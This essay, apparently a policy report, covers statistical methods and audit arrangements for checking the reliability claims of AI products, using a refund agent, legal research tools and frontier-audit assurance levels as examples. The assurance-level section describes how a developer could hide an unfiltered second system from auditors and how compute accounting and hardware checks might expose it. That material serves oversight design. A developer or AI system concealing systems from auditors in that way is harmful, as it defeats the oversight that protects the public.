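The number of trials needed grows in inverse proportion to the claimed failure probability, and for some systems it becomes impractically large. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to about 114 years.

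They also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to build several versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting, but experiments can't establish that the versions fail independently at such low rates. The second is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but finding the last few faults takes too long. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) illustrates the second problem with data from a command-and-control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

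Littlewood and Strigini express the limit as a prediction. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failure, and the observer has no other information about it, then

chance of running for a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After three days without a failure, the refund agent has a 50% chance of going three more days without one and a 9% chance of going thirty more. Someone who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion hours without failure.

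In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer at the time had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

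The argument is weaker for software that testers can run faster than real time, as Butler and Finelli acknowledge. If their system received one input a day and each input took a tenth of a second to test, the wait would fall from 1.14 million years to about 16 months. The refund agent is similar because the shop can replay requests in parallel. If each request takes a minute, 100 copies would process 300,000 in about two days.

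The harder task is to find 300,000 realistic requests and establish the right outcome for each. At two minutes each, this would take staff 10,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the testing software and its answer key then matter more. If an agent failed on 1 request in 50,000, twice the permitted rate, and errors in the answer key caused those failures to be marked correct, the test would show no failures.

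They also object when readers attribute a fixed limit to them, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They say the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

One reply to the classic argument is that testers rarely start from ignorance, and Bayesian inference lets them include what they already know. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and the results then shift those probabilities towards the rates that make the results likely. But few people could justify a full set of starting probabilities. An assessor may have good reason to think an agent is very reliable but no reason to think a failure rate of 1 in 7,000 is likelier than 1 in 9,000.

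Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 requests". It then assumes the least favourable starting probabilities that fit the statement. For a clean test, these put the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above the target of 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable agent has its best chance of passing. After n clean requests,

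confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

where θ is the starting confidence, ε is the rate it refers to and p is the target.

| Starting confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Clean requests needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires 2,995 requests. A starting confidence of 90% that the agent is good shortens the test by almost three quarters, while a starting confidence of 50% makes it slightly longer. The Bayesian test can be longer because the rule of three limits how often a bad agent would pass, whereas the Bayesian figure is the assessor's confidence that this particular agent is good.

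*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) argues that earlier estimates of the miles required ignored this kind of knowledge. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to tests that may not be independent. The assessor must then also state how confident they are that one failure makes another more or less likely.

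The weakness of the approach, shown in the last row of the table, is that an assessor who starts out confident enough needs no test, so a vendor could rely on optimism instead of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini insisted in 1993 that strong starting beliefs need a scientific basis, and they doubted that a good development record provides one. If a company's last five products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, their formula gives the next product a 6 in 7 chance of meeting its own. This calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

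In the refund agent, strong prior confidence seems reasonable for the gate's price rule, which is a few lines of code that engineers can check exhaustively. It seems much harder to justify for a language model that the provider has just replaced. An outsider should therefore ask for the prior confidence, the reasons for it and the result calculated without it.

### Stress tests and staged deployment

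The shop could also concentrate its tests on difficult requests. If failures could occur only in damage disputes, which make up a tenth of all requests, 300 disputes without a failure would be as informative as 3,000 ordinary requests without one. But the shop would have to know that simple requests never fail. Engineers can often assume that a bridge strong enough for a heavy lorry will hold a car. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no such continuity, so they regard stress testing more as a way to find faults than to measure reliability.

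Kaur is more optimistic about adversarial tests if the tester knows how well they distinguish good systems from bad ones. In one example, an expert's attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed attack cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000. If the attack also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would be much weaker evidence of safety. To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, the shop could put a wrong returns deadline into copies of its agent and count how often the testers notice. That count would still be weak evidence of how often they notice faults that nobody thought to plant.

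Another option is to accept a weaker claim at first and limit the consequences of failure. Littlewood and Strigini suggested loosening the requirements for some systems early in their working life and deciding openly how much risk is acceptable. Kalra and Paddock concluded that regulation of self-driving cars would have to adapt as evidence arrived.

The shop could start with 1,000 live requests whose outcomes staff check, then double the total at each stage. After N requests without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 3/N, so the shop should expect no more than about three failures in the next N. The possible damage therefore stays roughly constant at each stage, while the bound halves. If the shop begins with refunds under $50, the early results may not apply to larger ones. The shop must also start again when the model changes, which may happen long before it reaches 300,000 requests.

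### Recent guidance on statistics for AI evaluation

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on statistical models for AI evaluation. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure has a wider margin of error because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without differing clearly on the population it represents. The shop needs the second figure because its past requests are useful only as a sample of future ones.

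NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI model. On data from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, these statistical models often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, but they require more assumptions. They would help the shop less with a nearly perfect agent, because a test with almost no failures gives little information about which requests are difficult.

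Guidance for agents is less complete. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a separate draft until the end of March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented the group's findings on agent reliability. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

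Kaur proposes a reporting template that would let outsiders calculate a bound. It includes what counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of runs per prompt and how correlated those runs are. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading AI models, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none with the information needed to correct for correlated runs.

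## How an outsider checks a reliability figure

Exact counts let an outsider recalculate a vendor's bound, but the vendor still chose the requests and graded the answers. To avoid relying on those choices, the outsider has to run a separate test. Suppose the refund agent's vendor claims that it handles 99.9% of requests correctly, and the shop hires a checker who has no stake in the result.

### The procedure

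The checker should settle as much as possible before seeing any results, because afterwards either side could improve its case by redefining failure or leaving out requests that weaken it.

| Step | Access the checker needs | How a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and version | The full configuration and a fingerprint of it | The parties argue about what counts as a failure after seeing the results |
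| 2. Sample real use | The shop's own archive of messages and orders | The sample's mix differs from the archive's by more than chance |
| 3. Add hidden tests | A way to submit requests that the vendor hasn't seen | The agent improves on these tests but not on new ones like them |
| 4. Grade blind | The orders and the policy, without the vendor's figure | Two graders flag different requests |
| 5. Repeat runs | A copy of the shop's systems that can be reset | Later runs find that the order has already been refunded |
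| 6. Switch off components | Separate switches for the vote, the gate and so on | The log shows a component still working after the checker switched it off |
| 7. Stress the system | Permission to cause faults and send hostile messages | The log contains no trace of the faults |
| 8. Set an expiry | Notice of every later change | The fingerprint in use differs from the tested one |

If the version changed during the test, the vendor could repair each failure as it appeared, and the final count would describe a system that nobody had tested from start to finish. The checker can also deposit the test plan with a third party. For *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of AI tools for legal research, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) publicly registered their questions before the main test.

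The shop's archive for the past three months holds about 90,000 requests, and the checker draws 3,000 at random. The vendor's log would be a worse source because it may omit requests that never reached the agent. If a tenth of the archive is damage disputes, the sample should contain about 300. The count would fall outside the range 268 to 332 by chance only about one time in twenty, so a count outside it suggests a fault in the sampling.

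The vendor may have tuned the agent on the same archive, so the checker also writes 200 new requests. If the agent does much worse on these than on archived requests of the same type and difficulty, it may have learned the old answers. The checker should report results on the new requests separately, because their mix is artificial. The new requests stop being secret once the checker sends them through the vendor's system. Magesh and colleagues withheld a random half of their dataset from publication, but they had already typed all their questions into the vendors' websites.

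Two people grade each result without knowing the vendor's figure or each other's verdicts. When failures are rare, a high overall agreement rate is weak evidence that the graders agree on which requests failed. If each flagged nine of the 3,000 requests as failures, with none in common, they would still agree on 99.4% of them. The checker should therefore compare verdicts only on requests that at least one grader flagged, and have a third person settle the disputes.

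The checker runs each archived request once to measure the failure rate, then reruns the failures and a random hundred of the successes ten times each. A request that fails every time probably involves a rule that the agent misreads, which the vendor may be able to fix. If a request fails only occasionally, similar requests probably passed by luck. The checker should still count a failure that succeeds on a second run, even if the vendor wants to drop it, because each customer gets only one decision.

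In the stress tests, the checker makes the order database time out, sends a hundred requests at once and writes messages meant to trick the agent. These results also need to be reported separately, because the checker chose how often these problems would occur.

### Nine failures in 3,000 requests

The checker finds 9 failures among the 3,000 archived requests, a rate of 0.3%. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% on each side. Its lower limit is the failure rate at which 9 or more failures would happen 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 9 or fewer would. Solving for both gives

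0.14% ≤ failure rate ≤ 0.57%

The agent's reliability is therefore between about 99.43% and 99.86%, and the shop should expect between 1.4 and 5.7 failed requests a day. If the vendor's claim were true, the checker would expect 3 failures and would find 9 or more only about 0.4% of the time. The claim almost certainly doesn't hold for this version, with this definition of failure and this mix of requests.

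The vendor may have honestly reported a figure that never applied to this shop. Suppose the figure came from the 4,000-request test described earlier, which had 4 failures and in which damage disputes were half as common as at the shop. Reweighting those results to the shop's mix gives an expected count of between 4 and 5 failures in the checker's sample. With that expected count, chance alone would produce 9 or more failures about 4% of the time. The expected count is also uncertain because it depends heavily on two failed disputes. The checker's result also doesn't show how much harm the failures did, how the agent would perform at another shop or whether the next release will be better.

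The definition of failure could also change the result. Suppose that in three of the nine cases the agent paid the right customer the right amount but skipped the identity check. If those cases didn't count, six failures would remain, with an interval of 0.07% to 0.44%. The vendor's 0.1% falls inside that interval, so the test would neither refute nor establish the claim. If the parties hadn't agreed on a definition beforehand, each would now have a reason to prefer a different one.

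### What each component contributes

The vendor may credit the agent's reliability to a policy gate and a vote among three runs. To test this, the checker replays the same 3,000 requests with each component switched off in turn, using a copy of the payment system so that no money moves.

| Configuration | Failures |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 9 |
| Vote off | 12 |
| Gate off | 27 |
| Both off | 60 |

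With the gate on, three fewer requests failed when the vote was used than when it was not. Four requests failed only without the vote, and one failed only with it. If the vote had no effect, a split at least this favourable to it would still happen about 19% of the time. The checker should also run the complete system twice to see how many outcomes change between identical runs.

With the gate off, though, the vote prevents 33 failures. It seems almost useless in the complete system because the gate catches most of the same errors. If the shop dropped the vote to save money, it would lose little until someone broke a gate rule. Switching off one component at a time would have missed this. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of runs, since six components have 64 combinations and would need 192,000 runs. A reasonable compromise is to switch off each component alone and each pair together,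 which takes 22 configurations including the complete system.

The checker should also look for requests that succeed only when the gate is off. These may be good refunds that the gate blocked, and they would not be visible in the table's net totals.

### Pieces and the rate of 1 in 100,000

Outsiders often check advertised figures less thoroughly than this. Pieces Technologies, which sells documentation software to hospitals, advertised a rate of less than 1 severe hallucination (a false statement generated by the model) per 100,000. To test the rate, an outsider would need to know what the 100,000 referred to and which hallucinations qualified as severe. Pieces told Fierce Healthcare that it was developing a risk classification for hallucinations, which the wider industry lacked.

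In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced an agreement with Pieces. Paxton alleged that the company's advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, Healthcare Dive reported. The agreement runs for five years, according to HIPAA Journal. It requires Pieces to disclose any known or reasonably knowable limitations of its products, risks to patients and healthcare providers, and misuses that could make errors or harm more likely. Pieces said the settlement was not financial.

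The company denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. It also said the Attorney General's press release "misrepresents" the agreement, and pointed out that Texas could rescind it after as little as a year. The settlement didn't establish whether the rate was true.

Supporting a severe error rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 results with no severe errors, but a much smaller test could have given a hospital reason to doubt it. If the rate were true and measured per document, a random sample of 5,000 documents would contain a severe error less than 5% of the time, so even one would be evidence against the claim. A sample of 5,000 with no severe errors would be much weaker evidence for the claim, since it would only put the rate below about 1 in 1,700.

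### Workado and the wrong test data

Workado sold a detector that classified text as written by a person or by AI, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate, meaning that it classified 98.3% of all texts correctly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, traced the figure's source in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. Students in Norway, not Workado, had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on equal numbers of research abstracts by people and by ChatGPT.

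The students tested it on academic text, other text and a mixture, and published the results. Workado used the academic figure, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. On a mix of non-academic human and AI text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-generated text. Workado also advertised the detector for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, which the students hadn't used in training. The company didn't run its own tests under these conditions.

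The FTC mixed up two of these measures in its announcement. It gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general text, and an FTC official compared the product to a coin toss. In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the detector caught. If that figure and the 74.5% came from the same evenly split test, the detector correctly recognised about 96% of the human texts, while a coin toss would wrongly flag half of them. That difference matters to a student accused of cheating. The FTC also called the testing independent, but it was independent only of Workado, because the model's own developers ran the tests.

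The allegation doesn't depend on this slip, because even 74.5% is far below 98.3%. Workado agreed to a settlement, and FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) describes the resulting order. Workado must have reliable evidence, sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", for any claim about how well its detectors work. It must also keep that evidence and post a description of it within a day of making a claim. The FTC finalized the order in August 2025, and it lasts 20 years. A buyer could have found the problem without running a test, by comparing the advertisement with the students' published results.

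### Legal research tools advertised as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis advertised its research tool, Lexis+ AI, as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Its competitor Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Both companies' tools use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of legal documents and passes the results to a language model.

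Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. The LexisNexis claim is true only in the much narrower sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool could meet that standard by citing the same real case in every answer. When asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI described a real case that a different judge had decided.

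The test had 202 questions, including bar exam questions, questions on points where courts disagree and questions with a false premise. Refusals and answers without sources counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
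| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 | Nearly half |

Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, looks about as good as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it answered so few questions. A sample of 202 is small, but the interval for Lexis+ AI, about 12% to 23%, is well above zero, and one confirmed hallucination is enough to refute a claim of none. To test the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the original labels and agreed with them on 85%. That agreement is high enough to distinguish a 17% hallucination rate from zero, but far too low to check a claim of 99.9% reliability.

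Magesh and colleagues could not switch off retrieval. As a rough substitute, they gave the same questions to GPT-4 without a legal database, and it hallucinated 43% of the time, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The Westlaw tool appears to have used GPT-4 too, but the ten-point difference between them can't be attributed to retrieval alone, because the rest of the software differed and the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge, which may have led it to guess more. They learned more by comparing the retrieved documents with the answers. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, and faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of those from Westlaw.

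Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test its Westlaw tool, so the first version of the Stanford study covered only one of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (LawSites, 2024) reported that Thomson Reuters then objected that this product wasn't meant for researching primary law. The company granted access to the Westlaw tool after the study came out, and that tool hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI. LexisNexis promoted the original results in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), which emphasised its lead over Thomson Reuters.

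Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer in those tests, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company also said that the study included types of question it rarely or never saw. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were deliberately hard and that only the vendors know what mix of questions users ask. They say they tested whether retrieval had solved the problem, not how often users encounter it.

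The mix may explain much of the gap between 42% and 90%. Different treatment of incomplete answers can't explain all of it, because the Westlaw tool would reach only 67% even if every incomplete answer counted as accurate. Stricter grading might account for some of the rest, but an outsider would need the company's questions and grades to find out.

In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) of Thomson Reuters later preferred the word "errors", because many people use "hallucination" only for fabrications. *United States v. Farris* (2026) supports the broader term. In that case, a US appeals court criticised a lawyer for briefs drafted with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the briefs cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. A check for invented cases would have missed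 these errors, though one lawyer's briefs can't show how often they occur.

A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), followed more of the procedure above. It used 200 questions that vendors hadn't seen and sent each one to every product at least three times. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing which product had written it. Three legal products and ChatGPT scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. But vendors could withdraw before publication, which may have made the published results look better than the market as a whole. The vendors that had signed up for legal research in an earlier Vals AI study chose not to join this one, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

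Thomson Reuters has since built its own benchmark. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, August 2026) describes a review by experienced attorneys of CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. The tasks may be more realistic than single questions, but the vendor chose them. Even a perfect score on 50 tasks would be compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

### When a finding expires

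Magesh and colleagues noticed that Lexis+ AI's answers changed during their testing, but they couldn't tell whether the underlying model or the vendor's own software had changed. LexisNexis released a second-generation version soon after they finished, and the researchers say their results don't cover it. Legal IT Insider expected vendors to object that their products had also changed since the Vals AI tests, which were run in July and published in October.

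Even a small edit to the refund agent's instructions can cause enough failures to reach the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000. Suppose someone adds a line asking the agent to be more understanding with unhappy customers. About 100 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests are damage disputes. If the new line makes the agent wrongly approve one more of them a day, that alone reaches the limit. A new model could change far more decisions, and a new tool makes possible failures that the old test couldn't have included.

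Some changes require less work than others.

| Change | What the checker should do |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Repeat the full test |
| Edited instructions or examples | Repeat the full test |
| New tool or wider permissions | Repeat the full test, with added requests that could lead the agent to use them |
| Changed gate rule | Run the recorded proposals through the new rule, then retest every request where its decision differs |
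| Changed returns policy | Write a new answer key, then repeat the full test |
| Different mix of requests | Reweight the old results, and test any new type of request |

The gate takes less work to recheck because it is ordinary code. If the new rule gives the same decision on every recorded proposal, the old results for those requests remain valid. If the gate now blocks something it used to allow, the model receives a different reply and may do something new, so the checker has to run that request again. For a full test, the checker should draw a fresh sample, because the vendor will have studied the nine failures and may have fixed only those.

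The finding also needs an end date, since customers and their complaints change even if the software doesn't. For the refund agent, the finding might be that release 14 failed on 0.14% to 0.57% of requests like those of the past three months, and that this result expires after another three months, or sooner if a change calls for a full test.

A provider may replace the model without telling anyone, and most customers have no proof of which model ran. The shop can check for a change by choosing 20 borderline requests that the agent approves about half the time and running each one ten times a week in a test copy. If approvals rose from 50% to 70% of those 200 runs, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The rise wouldn't show whether the agent had become better or worse, but it would be a reason to stop relying on the old figure and test again.

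## Who verifies, with what access and under what rules

The checker who found nine failures in 3,000 refund requests had no stake in the result, but someone had to pay for the work. If two people each spend two minutes on every request, the grading alone takes 200 hours, which a small shop may not be able to afford. The usual alternative is for the vendor to pay, as companies pay the accountants who audit their books.

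### Who pays the checker

A vendor that pays for a check can hire someone else next year, so a checker who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes two less obvious problems. The checker may have helped design the controls under review, or may accept a scope so narrow that it omits the main risks. Both problems are real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and so has an interest in strict rules about who may do them.

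After several heads of AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions are that no AI company may own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment may depend on the findings. Evaluators might still fear losing their next contract, so the letter also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

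Other sources of money have their own problems.

| Who pays | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Access is easier to arrange | It can replace a strict checker |
| The customer | Wants to find the faults | May be too small to pay or to demand access |
| All developers, through a levy, with a third party assigning checkers | No company chooses its own checker | Someone has to run the scheme and resist lobbying |
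| Government | Can compel access by law | Political pressure |
| An insurer | Loses money if it misses a fault | Has little reason to look for harm it doesn't cover |
| A university or foundation | No commercial tie to the vendor | The vendor can refuse access |

The last weakness delayed the Stanford test of Westlaw's legal research tool. Public money doesn't guarantee independence either. The US government's AI evaluation centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

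The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed because it had approved Enron's books. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, gives this as an example to support some people's view that reputation is enough to keep paid auditors honest. The example also supports the opposite view, since the risk of collapse didn't stop Andersen from approving the books.

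For large AI developers, I think a levy with assigned checkers is the best option in principle, but it needs an institution that doesn't exist yet. The shop could share the cost with the vendor's other customers. Ten shops could jointly pay for the stress tests and the tests that switch off components, but each would still need a sample of its own requests, because their customers and returns policies differ.

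### Tests, publication and a check on the checker

A company that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should set their own metrics and criteria instead of confirming the ones a company selected. It also calls for secure test environments where the company can't watch or influence the tests. Otherwise, the company could learn the questions and prepare for them next time.

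Even if every checker is honest, a vendor could commission several tests and release only the best result. The contract should therefore let the checker publish its findings whatever the result, and the vendor should disclose every test it commissions.

Vendors have a legitimate interest in seeing a report before publication because it may contain factual errors, such as a refund graded against last year's policy. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct these errors. The AI Evaluator Forum would also allow a company to request redactions for a limited time, but only to protect things like trade secrets, customers' data and public safety, not to avoid embarrassment.

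Someone also has to check the checker's work. If the checker missed three failures and a colleague regraded a random tenth of the requests, the colleague would have a 27% chance of seeing any of them. Planting known errors works better for a single test. For the whole industry, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a checker's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies.

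### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose a scale for how much readers can rely on an audit of a leading AI developer. Each higher AI Assurance Level (AAL) gives auditors more access and requires them to take less on trust. The readiness column contains the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Access | What auditors still assume | Readiness | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
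| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, control over some safety filters and a few internal documents, usually for some weeks | The company's statements are largely true | Feasible, with early pilots complete | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the insides of key systems, sample logs, safety documents and staff interviews, for months | Unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
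| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything, for years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of that plus tamper-evident logs throughout, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Nobody has an entirely new way to cheat or an unknown attack on well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |

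Suppose a developer secretly runs a second system with its safety filters removed. AAL-1 auditors examine one system and would probably never learn of the other. At AAL-2, auditors confirm that the model they tested is the one the company deploys, and they rerun some of the company's evaluations to check whether it reported the results accurately. They could still miss the second system.

AAL-3 auditors would also account for the company's computing power. If the chips did more work than the known systems require, the auditors could ask what else was running. A determined company might falsify those accounts, so AAL-4 auditors would check the hardware itself, and even destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need AAL-4 to verify a treaty.

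AAL-1 is certainly feasible now for a company willing to grant the access, and AAL-2 should be too, since the period in which the paper forecast it would become feasible has passed. In January the researchers called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and their dates for both depend on investment starting soon. They say the costs are very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

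### Where one reliability figure fits

The levels apply to a whole company, while a reliability figure is a single claim about one of its products. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks an audit should cover into misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Unreliability falls under unintended behaviour, so the refund check covers a small part of one category. Within that part it goes deeper than AAL-1, because the checker sees the full configuration and can switch off every safeguard.

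A sound result for one product can mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several forms. The vendor may have a riskier release with other customers, or it may protect the agent well but leave the servers that store customers' messages exposed. Components that are safe on their own may also be unsafe together. The shop cannot judge any of these risks from the nine failures in 3,000 requests.

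The opposite mistake is also possible. An AAL-2 auditor might confirm that a model developer followed its own release procedure and reported its test results honestly. The refund agent built on that model could still misread the returns policy ten times a day, and the auditor would miss these errors because they never saw the policy.

The assurance level is also separate from the statistical confidence level. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 10% chance that the vendor gave the checker a better system than the one it sells, which would make the results worthless. The test can then justify at most 90% confidence in the claim. Testing 30,000 requests instead of 3,000 wouldn't raise that limit, but confirming that the tested version is the one in use would.

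### The argument over mandatory audits

The case for requiring audits soon is that the public can't check companies' claims itself. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so publishing more documents won't settle whether the claims are true. Outsiders also have good reason to distrust companies that check their own work, given the record of self-checking in other industries. The law firm Cooley sees lawmakers moving toward outside checks as well. According to its *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), earlier laws rely mainly on what developers report about themselves, and Illinois has now added independent verification.

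Lawmakers may mistake access for proof. Leading AI companies have promised to let outside evaluators see their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results useful. An auditor could spend a month in the vendor's office, read every safety document and interview the staff without testing the system on a single refund request. That audit might find serious problems, but it would not establish an upper bound on the system's failure rate.

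Supporters of audits can largely accept this. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to disclose their methods and what access they had, as well as their findings, and AAL-2 requires them to reproduce some of the company's tests. The remaining disagreement is whether a law will require that much. A law that requires only access, or only a report, may produce an expensive document that contains little evidence.

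Another objection, which Krywko raises in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*), is that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a developer changes its model every month, an annual test covers one version in twelve. Brundage and colleagues reply that findings should carry conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They would review slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically.

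The objection that verification methods are immature seems much stronger for some claims than for others. Nobody has a settled method for showing that a model couldn't help someone build a weapon, because a more skilled tester might succeed where earlier ones failed. But estimating how often a system issues wrong refunds takes only a random sample, established statistics and a clear definition of failure. Immature methods are therefore a poor reason to delay checks of ordinary reliability claims like this one.

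The third worry is that audits protect companies more than the public. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. A company can advertise a favourable report or produce it in court after an accident, even if the audit left out the cause. Desai warns that customers may read a narrow finding as an endorsement of the whole system. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger of a "checkbox exercise". They would give auditors some legal protection, but only if the auditors follow established practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability.

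I think this worry is the hardest to answer, because the remedies depend on details that companies will lobby over. Publishing the audit's scope helps, as does requiring the auditor to report to the board and the regulator as well as to management. A narrow mandatory audit would still be better than none if the report made the omissions obvious, but a buyer who sees only a badge won't know what the audit left out.

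### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies should have: internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers.

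The accord created no legal duties and set no dates. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on some dates in December.

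| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

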